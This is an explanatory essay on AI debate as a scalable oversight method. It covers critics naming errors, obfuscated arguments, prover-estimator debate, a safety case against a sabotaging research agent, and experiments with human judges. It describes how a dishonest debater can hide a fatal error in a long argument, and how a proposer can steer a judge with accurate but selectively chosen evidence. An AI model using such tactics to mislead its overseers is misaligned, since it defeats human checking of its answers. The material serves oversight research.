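Sometimes the quickest way to refute an answer is to ignore the argument for it. Suppose a proposer gives a long argument that 8,051 is a prime number, and a critic replies that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The judge can check the reply with one multiplication, without knowing which line of the argument was wrong.

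*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows that judges can benefit from opposing speeches even when neither speech responds to the other. A version of Claude 2 read a story and wrote a speech for each of two answers to a question about it. It wrote each speech without seeing the opposing one, though it could anticipate objections. A judge model saw both speeches but not the story. Software marked which quotations were genuine. On 500 questions set aside for testing, the judge was right 73.1% of the time at the start of training and 77.7% after 50 steps. A judge that saw no speeches stayed at about 67%.

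The experiment had no condition that required critics to name a specific error, so it cannot show which kind of reply helps more. It also favours replies that argue a rival case, because the judge has not read the story and learns about it only from the quotations.

The wrong verdicts in the NYU debates give some support both to free-form rebuttal and to requiring critics to name a specific error. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed, which suggests that judges wanted a fuller case for the right answer. In 21%, a debater's failure to respond to the opponent contributed. The team could assign several causes to the same verdict.

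Supporters of charges can accept the factorisation of 8,051 by letting critics make a charge against the conclusion, provided they supply a witness. They would still exclude a rival case that the judge cannot check locally, such as the second calendar calculation. This exclusion is a drawback when no single piece of evidence settles the question. For example, the answer to why a character left home might depend on six remarks scattered through a story, each of them weak evidence. A critic can present all six as a case for another motive, but no single remark is a witness against the proposer's answer.

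### Small errors and quibbling

A rule that rewards any proven error gives critics a reason to look for the easiest error to prove. Suppose a 40-page report concludes that a bridge is unsafe and misstates the date of one inspection by a day. A critic who cannot fault the engineering can still point out the wrong date, and the judge will agree that it is an error. If one proven error wins the debate, a sound report loses. Proposers would also have a reason to leave out useful detail, since any extra statement could contain an error that loses them the debate.

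The requirement to show dependence works well in this example, because nothing about the bridge depends on the date. It works less well when the debaters dispute whether an error is relevant. If the report misstates the thickness of one steel plate, the judge may need to understand the load calculations to know whether the mistake matters.

Free-form debate also permits quibbling. Its advantage is that the judge may disregard a quibble, but a critic rewarded according to the judge's confidence still gains from any quibble that sways the judge. The NYU team expected that punishing exposed falsehoods would become more useful as debaters improve, because better debaters should make fewer honest mistakes. If so, the quibbling objection should weaken over time, at least for careless slips.

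### An accurate transcript that still steers the judge

All of these arguments concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine what else a judge may come to believe from a debate that ends correctly. In their example, the proposer argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but also has an interest in suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Without making any false claim for a critic to find, it can prove the bridge is unsafe using evidence that suggests poor maintenance, and omit other evidence that would prove the same thing without that suggestion.

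Their formal result uses Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for computations with uncertain steps, including those that depend on human judgement. At each step, the proposer estimates the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a random draw based on the estimate sets that bit. If the critic disputes the latest estimate, the judge tests it by sampling and rules against the proposer if the estimate is off by at least 1/(4*d*). Here *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer.

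Holland and colleagues consider a proposer who wants to reveal a hidden hypothesis that is either true or false. It makes an honest estimate at each step, then adds a small amount Δ if the hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. They prove two things about this strategy:

- If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs "yes".
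- Over *T* steps, what the judge sees reveals an amount of information about the hidden hypothesis that grows at least in proportion to *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*), where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis in bits.

If *K* is 1, then *d* is 150, and the judge tolerates errors of up to about 0.17 percentage points in a single estimate. The proposer can shift each estimate by up to about 0.04 points with almost no effect on its chance of winning. With shifts of that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Halving the shift quadruples the number of steps required.

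The result assumes an honest critic and enough samples to make the estimates accurate. The bound on information also assumes every step's probability lies between 1% and 99%, because steps that are almost certain leave little room for a shift. The hidden hypothesis must be uncertain at the start. Many steps in a mathematical proof would fail the probability condition, while a long series of human judgements might meet it.

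Holland and colleagues measure how much information the judge's view of the debate contains about the hypothesis, whether or not the judge notices it. They do not measure persuasion. The bridge example makes it plausible that selected evidence could change a judge's beliefs about maintenance, but the theorem does not show that it would.

The proposed remedy lets the critic allege that the last *W* estimates have drifted in one direction, as well as dispute the latest one. The judge then tests all *W* estimates and looks at their average error. An unbiased proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer that shifts its estimates by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most once in 150 debates. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/(16*d*). Catching a shift a tenth as large takes 25,600 steps, and the judge has to sample every one.

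The result therefore weakens the case for having critics challenge single steps, but it does less to support free-form rebuttal, because the remedy is still a specific allegation with an exact test. In the bridge debate, a free-form critic could point out that the evidence about maintenance is one-sided, but a judge asked to rule only on safety would still rule for the proposer.

### Which faults a charge can capture

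In every row of the table, the critic has noticed the fault and is allowed to name an implied claim. The last column lists what the judge needs besides an objection to a single statement or step.

| Fault | Can a charge capture it? | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | A reason to think the conclusion depends on it |
| Step that does not follow | Yes | A reason to think no other support is enough |
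| One missing fact, as in the e-census claim | Yes, by naming the implied claim and supplying the fact | Confirmation that the proposer relies on the implied claim |
| Selective evidence, as in the poverty figures | Partly, by naming the unsupported inference | The evidence that the proposer left out |
| Misleading emphasis, as in the drug report | Only by disputing the overall conclusion | A fresh weighing of all the evidence |
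| Wrong answer with a short disproof, such as 8,051 = 83 × 97 | Yes, if the rules allow charges against the conclusion | Nothing more |
| Wrong answer opposed by many weak clues | Rarely | A full case for the other answer |
| Small shifts in the same direction over many steps | Only if a charge may cover the whole series | Tests of every step in the series |
| Right answer supported by facts chosen to suggest something else | No, if every step is accurate | A reply about the suggestion, and a reason to consider it |

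## Arguments that are wrong although nobody can say where

A critic can name only the errors it has found. A dishonest proposer can exploit this by building an argument whose error neither debater can find.

The OpenAI team ran into this problem after replacing free text with structured rounds and cross-examination. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it. Other researchers had already pointed out that perfect play might take more computation than real debaters have. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could create this situation deliberately, and that the result was hard to tell from honest argument.

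### Hiding one false statement among many

The dishonest debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends both the subclaim and the inference in the same way.

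A version in formal logic shows how the error gets lost. Suppose the proposer wants to defend the false claim that 1 March 2100 is a Tuesday, and offers two statements:

1. The 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even.
2. If that digit is even, then 1 March 2100 is a Tuesday.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So statement 2 is false if the digit is even, and statement 1 is false if it is odd. Exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which because nobody has computed the digit.

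The proposer can now split each statement again using another unknown digit. To defend a statement S, it asserts "if the new digit is even, then S" and "if the first statement is true, then S". Both are true if S is true, but if S is false, exactly one is false, and the new digit determines which. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. A critic using the halving protocol would have to guess at every split.

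A judge would notice that pi has nothing to do with the calendar, which is why the recipe for real debates calls for subclaims that sound relevant. The example in Barnes and Christiano's post is closer to a real dispute. It concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that nobody is known to have factored. The question is whether it has prime factors smaller than itself. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors, so an honest debater reports the result of such a test and proves that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater chooses some number X and makes two claims:

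1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim is false, but a critic who could always tell which half to attack could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong, because the test shows that factors exist. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

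Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be fairly easy to find, and that the factors would be harder to find. Failing to find a mistake would then support the honest proof but be little evidence for or against the dishonest one.

The physics questions worried Barnes and Christiano more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every statement. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. Two that they partly wrote out each had about 30 statements and were less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single statement, which they thought was probably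 too much to ask.

### Five conditions

An obfuscated argument defeats debate only if several things are true together:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
2. Only a few steps are wrong, so almost any step the judge looks at will be right.
3. The argument is too long to search.
4. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.
5. When an honest debater defends a true argument of similar length, it can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

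Without the last condition, the judge could accept arguments in which a flaw would be easy to find and distrust the rest. The honest debater may be unable to show that a flaw would be easy to find, either because it would be hard to find or because the debater doesn't know. The debater may also know from experience that a flaw would be easy to find but have no way to show it. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach is clean and another will get messy, but be unable to explain why to a lay judge.

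The same gap between knowing and explaining makes dishonest arguments hard to spot by their style. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step. An honest expert defending such an answer in a debate may have to construct a long argument unlike the reasoning that led to it, so an argument can look contrived and still be honest.

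### Two rules that fail

Suppose the proposer's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false.

If the critic loses unless it names a real error, it wins one debate in 1,000, so *f* is 0.001 in the earlier model of the judge's accuracy. If the judge still rules correctly on 90% of charges, its overall accuracy is 50.04%, barely better than chance.

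The judge could also check some steps at random. Ten checks have a 1% chance of finding the false step, and the judge needs 500 for an even chance. If half of all such arguments are sound and half contain one false step, ten checks that find no error lower the probability that this one is flawed only from 50% to 49.7%.

If critics don't have to name a specific error, they can win by saying that there must be one somewhere. They can say this about any long argument, and it sounds reasonable because small doubts add up. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. A judge who reasons this way will reject every argument of that length, including the correct ones. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.99% confident in each step, and few people can distinguish that from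 99.9%.

Under each rule, the judge reaches the same verdict on nearly all long arguments, true or false. The judge needs evidence that distinguishes true arguments from false ones, and the debaters have none.

Random checks work much better when a wrong argument has to contain many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten checks would find at least one about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

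A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start and quote from each other's. The team agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. That restriction removes most of what debate was supposed to add. Barnes and Christiano argue that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only conclusions in MA (roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins), not everything in PSPACE. A single model can already establish conclusions in MA by supplying a written proof.

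Free-form rebuttal doesn't remove the problem either. The team also saw the tactic in free-text debates, although its value there was less clear because dishonest debaters had many other ways to confuse the judge. A free-form critic can argue directly that the conclusion is false, but unless that argument is short enough to check, the judge has two long arguments for opposite conclusions and can't search either for errors.

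### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the error. The first version of its main theorem defined one of its conditions incorrectly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected definition and proof.

The proposer is called the prover, and an estimator takes the critic's place. A debate goes as follows:

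1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out whether the original claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
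5. The prover chooses one subclaim to dispute next. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new target, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When the claim in dispute is small enough, the judge rules on it, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in steps 4 and 6. The prover also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's ruling at the end counts most.

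Suppose the prover answers "yes" in the earlier example of a false argument with 1,000 steps. It splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps, then one of those into ten blocks of ten, then one of those into single steps. The estimator knows that the claim is false and that one step is wrong, but not which one.

| Claim in dispute | Estimator's probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| The whole argument | 0% |
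| A block of 100 steps | 90% |
| A block of 10 steps | 99% |
| A single step | 99.9% |

These figures are consistent. Under the estimator's probabilities, exactly one of the ten large blocks is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, so the whole claim is false in every random draw, which matches its opening estimate of 0%. The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations because if it gave each block an independent 90%, all ten would be true 35% of the time, contradicting that estimate. The OpenAI team had found a small version of this problem in its own debates. An honest debater who knew that one of two claims was false, but not which, needed to be able to say that the first was 50% likely and that the second was certainly false if the first was true.

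The prover chooses which block and which step to pursue, and it usually arrives at a true step. If it says that 99.9% is too low and the judge finds the step true, it gains 0.001. In one debate out of 1,000, it arrives at the false step and loses 0.999. Over 1,000 debates these gains and losses cancel out, and the earlier rounds also break even on average, so the prover earns nothing by defending the false answer. It would have received the opening payment for a right answer that it could defend.

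### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and one about dishonest provers. Both results use two numbers. The first, ρ (rho), measures how much small errors in the subclaims can change the answer to the main claim, and the second, *d*, is the number of times the prover splits a claim.

The first result is that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. The prover must know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, and its argument must be stable in a sense explained in the next part of this section. The second result is that, for any prover strategy, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so wrong answers reduce the reward. The second result does not require stability, so a dishonest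 prover can't gain an advantage by splitting an easy question into impossibly hard ones.

The estimator in the second result needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, because it consults a copy of the prover's strategy. Its probabilities for the subclaims only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them apart from the truth on average. But the computing power needed grows steeply with the number of subclaims per split, in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That figure is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for the ten in the example above, so the prover has to split claims into very few parts.

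The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because it constructs the estimator through a series of corrections that each require knowing the true answers. Developers would have to rely on training to find a similar strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

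They also show that if training reaches a point where the prover can hardly improve its reward, given that the estimator will adapt to whatever it does, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This requires the prover's knowledge and the stability of its arguments to each fail on at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With ρ = 2, three splits (*d* = 3) and ε = 1%, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on at most one question in 1,600.

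These results concern averages over many debates. The judge can't tell from a single debate whether the answer is right, because the payoffs depend on random draws and on which subclaim the prover chose. Prover-estimator debate is therefore a way to train a model, but it doesn't replace a debate that someone reads to settle one question.

### Stability, and a true proof that loses

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, suppose that under the estimator's probabilities, each subclaim gets the wrong answer with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then gets the wrong answer with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are combined.

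Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies do. An estimator has to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority, leaving a tie at 30 each. If it spreads its doubt evenly, it has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong to reject the claim with certainty, so ρ is 4. An honest prover that knows the studies are sound can challenge an error as large as 25%.

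Suppose a claim requires all ten of its parts to be true. If the estimator is certain that exactly one part is wrong, it can reject the claim with certainty while giving each part only a 10% probability of being wrong. Here ρ is 10. Over several splits these probabilities shrink further, as in the table.

This causes trouble when the argument is correct. Suppose the prover has a valid proof with 1,000 steps, the protocol sets its rewards for ρ = 2, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before: 0%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%. An honest estimator would have said 100% throughout and lost only the opening payment of 1/2⁴ = 0.0625. The dishonest estimator avoids that payment by opening with 0%, breaks even on average in the middle rounds, and loses 0.001 when the judge confirms the last step. It loses less by lying, so it lies, and the valid proof earns the prover almost nothing.

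Setting the rewards for ρ = 10 would make honesty the better strategy again, because the opening reward would fall to 0.0001. But the prover's rewards for right and wrong answers would also differ by only that amount, which is too small to be much use in training. Arguments that are stable for a small ρ give a much stronger signal. With three ten-way splits, ordinary recursive debate needs about 10³ = 1,000 debates on average before a critic who guesses finds the flaw. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to give a useful signal.

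Mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of unstable arguments, because one false line can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and using prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all important questions fall neatly into these two groups. A legal case could belong to both, since it may rest on many witnesses and also on one indispensable reading of a statute.

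The prover needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. In a software example, the prover submits a large change to a program and the estimator has to judge whether it works. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but the estimator can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the prover supplies enough overlapping tests, the estimator can doubt any one of them and still be confident in the program. If the prover has hidden a fault that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to the prover's claims, and the prover can't show which of those probabilities are unreasonable.

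### Who has to find the error

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the critic to locate the error. The estimator only has to spread its doubt sensibly over the places where the error might be. The prover has a related duty, because it can earn a reward only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find anything specific to object to, the estimator has the advantage, whereas the proposer had it under the rule that critics must name a specific error.

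The protocol therefore rejects the doubtful cases. It can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, so it rewards neither. This is a safe way to fail for a developer who mainly fears false answers, but it means the system can't be rewarded for some correct answers, even when both debaters know they are correct.

Prover-estimator debate also loses some protections that other protocols offer. Under cross-examination, a debater who uses a term in two senses risks exposure, as in the argument that counted the prime number 5 twice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that prover-estimator debate doesn't punish inconsistencies between subclaims at the same level. A prover could define a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one of them would not notice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hope that a later protocol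 can combine the two methods.

### Stability in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would use debate to train the agent to answer honestly, and would keep training it while it is in use. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate as its example, and one of its key assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments.

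Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process too large to carry out, in which somebody writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and human judges examine every branch. They suppose that this process would produce mostly true answers. They then need to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers while following only one branch. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this step, because the full process would expose their hidden errors and a single debate would probably miss them.

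Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove that threat, but it requires stability. Training can only approximate the ideal process, so the safety case also has to show that small differences in probability don't change the final answers. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this claim and left the space for evidence blank. They note that the gap affects usefulness more directly than safety, since the protocol would give no answer to an unstable question. If most questions that matter in AI research are unstable, the agent would be safe on this point but of little use. They do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

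### How often such arguments arise

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are a practical problem comes mainly from the OpenAI team. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite its debates as a sign that training may tend towards obfuscation in some settings. The team showed that skilled people could deliberately build such arguments on a range of physics puzzles. This does not show how often the arguments would appear in other subjects, or how often models trained to win would discover them. The team suggested that models may be better than people at building them.

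It is also uncertain how well hidden the errors were. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the team's examples, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. If an expert new to the examples could find most of the flaws in an hour, the critics in those debates needed more time or skill, and requiring critics to name a specific error could still work.

Later theory hasn't settled the matter. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, assumes all-powerful debaters who can always find the faulty step, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. An early attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, on long multiple-choice problems with known answers, ran into failures that the researchers blamed on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how such training works. That result is better evidence about whether the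 remedy works in practice than about how common obfuscated arguments are.

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues listed two questions for experiments to answer: whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted, and whether stability is a real obstacle. Irving, commenting on the protocol, wrote that oversight experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". If he is right, the lack of reported obfuscated arguments in those experiments is only weak evidence that such arguments are rare. He said he and his colleagues hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets designed to probe for obfuscated arguments.

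## What experiments with human judges show

Experiments with human judges have mostly tested whether debate helps at all. None of the main ones measured the effect of requiring critics to name a specific error. A test of that would give two groups of judges the same arguments, some sound and some flawed, and the same critics. The critics would have to name a false claim or a bad step in one group, and could reply however they liked in the other. The OpenAI team tried both styles of debate in 2019, but changed many rules at once and did not measure accuracy.

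The existing studies each cover part of the question. In the debate experiments, researchers counted how many of people's verdicts were right, but critics could usually argue without naming a specific error. In the critique experiments, critics pointed to specific faults, but researchers mostly counted the faults people found and did not check whether people then accepted the right answers.

### Replies to an assigned argument

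The first of these debate experiments had no rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short snippets from the passage. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. They answered some questions with the full passage alone, some with the passage and snippets, and some with the passage, snippets and arguments.

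The snippets helped workers choose the right answer, but adding the arguments did not. Workers were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% with the snippets, and 68–72% when they also had the arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because each was written independently, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other.

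They tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers saw the arguments for both answers and replied to one. The researchers told them to respond to that argument rather than simply argue for the other answer. The rubric for hiring writers resembled the grades of critique described earlier. A reply scored three out of five on engagement if it only vaguely mentioned a deficiency, four if it pointed one out, and five if it also gave evidence. In a sample of finished replies that the researchers checked, 90% of those supporting right answers and 85% of those supporting wrong ones clearly responded to the assigned argument.

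One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them to bounty hunters. The objection to the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The objection to the right answer is that the argument for it is deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent. Both objections identify a fault, but the second is spurious because ill intent would not make the masters bounty hunters. Writers had an incentive to try such objections because they earned $0.75 for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and $0.20 for each they persuaded to choose a right one.

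The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot. They had the story and made two judgements, one before they saw the replies and one after, with up to five minutes for each. They could also abstain, and the researchers changed the payments partway through to encourage abstaining.

| What judges had besides the story | When abstaining paid | Right at first judgement | Right at second judgement |
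|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | Below 60% sure | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Snippets, arguments and replies | Below 60% sure | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Snippets | Below 75% sure | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Snippets, arguments and replies | Below 75% sure | 60.6% | 64.7% |

The replies made little difference. Under the second payment scheme, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 percentage points after judges read the replies, but it also rose by 3.4 points when judges had no arguments or replies to read. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments or the second round when they excluded abstentions.

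This is the debate experiment most relevant to naming errors, because the writers had to address a particular argument. Its result suggests that specific replies do not automatically help. But the comparison was with no argument at all, so the experiment cannot show whether such replies work better or worse than free-form rebuttal. The judges could also look things up in the story, which left the writers less to contribute, and there were so few judges that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Some questions were about interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the losing argument on these might contain no plain error to name.

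### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Later experiments hid the story from the judge, who then had to rely on the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters and judges were 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. They could attack the opponent's case or build their own. The judge decided when to end the debate, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

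Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters in three-round debates. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. In the final test, the researchers collected 953 verdicts from judges who had already practised for several weeks.

| Debaters | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
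|---|---|---|
| People, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, in the same study | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, in Khan and colleagues' study | 88% | 78% |

Judges in Khan and colleagues' study who had neither the story nor any debaters were right 60% of the time. The ten-point gain over consultancy in the first row is less certain than the gain in the last row. It is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The researchers also introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and by then the group of participants had changed.

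Both studies show that people can judge well when debaters argue freely. Khan and colleagues note that the original 2018 proposal was stricter, because the judge ruled on only one part of the dispute, and conclude that judging the whole transcript is already useful. Neither study tested the stricter version, so they don't show whether it would have done better or worse.

Some details suggest that responding to the opponent matters. Judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people, and debate between copies of GPT-4 was no better than consultancy. But GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much per round as people did and often reused quotations, so its debates may have failed for lack of evidence.

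Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than human debaters, but their judges were less accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests this is because a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't. If so, an opponent helps even without speaking, because the judge can give some weight to claims the opponent leaves unchallenged. That inference is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to find errors, and requiring critics to name a specific error has the same weakness.

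Finding the decisive point is not always enough. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in that study, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. A rule requiring debaters to begin their reply by naming the error in one sentence might have prevented some of these mistakes. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, so no rule about rebuttals could have helped.

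Khan and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge could comment after each round, for example by asking a debater to clarify a point. Judges were exactly as accurate as when they read a finished debate. So letting judges ask for specifics did not help, at least in debates where the judge's main obstacle was not having read the source text. When judges went wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, most often by choosing poor quotations.

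### What a verified quotation can settle

In Khan and colleagues' debates, software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's text exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation is therefore close to the witness that Marro and colleagues describe, because the judge can rely on it without seeing the rest of the story. For example, if one debater claims that a character never left the ship, the other can settle the dispute by quoting a sentence in which she walks through the airlock.

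The software cannot determine whether a quotation is in context or what it means. It is also little help with claims that something is absent from the story. For example, a judge who cannot see the story cannot confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters. But the opponent could disprove that claim with a single quotation, so if the opponent offers none, the judge has some reason to accept it.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. When they tested this with a model as judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote.

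When the story is hidden, a quotation can help the judge without exposing any error, so it is difficult to say what produced the gains. The snippets in the one-turn experiment helped even people who read no arguments. The high accuracy in the hidden-story debates is weak evidence about tasks where the judge can see the whole proof or program. Khan and colleagues similarly warn that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information, while future models may also reason better than their judges.

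### Fallacies that the opponent leaves alone

Two experiments from 2026 had mixed results for human judges. Carro and colleagues concluded that people correct their judgements through debate, while weaker models do not. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that bad arguments can sway people even when an opponent is present.

Liu and colleagues used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument. Some speeches contained fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men (misrepresentations of the opponent's position). Others used needless jargon, ran longer than necessary, or exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. The 369 participants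 each judged one debate without having read the story.

To create each manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged from the ordinary version, so the opponent could not respond to the planted fallacy. The experiment therefore tests what judges do when a fallacy is present and no critic names it.

Together, the four styles moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero. Liu and colleagues had screened the debates beforehand, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none the other way. Fallacies that haven't been selected for their effect may therefore influence verdicts less.

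After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. This fits the idea that a critic could protect judges by naming the fallacy for them. But someone who has already rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. Repeating the experiment with an opponent who names the planted fallacy in half of the debates would help to settle this and come close to directly testing the value of naming errors.

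The judges found the task hard. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier than the other two.

Participants could also explain their verdicts, and 242 did. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Physical evidence is the part of a detective story most like a checkable fact, so the difference gives some support for having critics point the judge to such facts. Liu and colleagues caution that this difference does not show that telling people to look at physical evidence would make them more accurate.

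### Finding planted flaws in summaries

Critique experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a specific objection. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. One summary, for example, described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Reviewers had the passage but were told to read only as much of it as they needed. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

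Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. This is good evidence that specific critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss.

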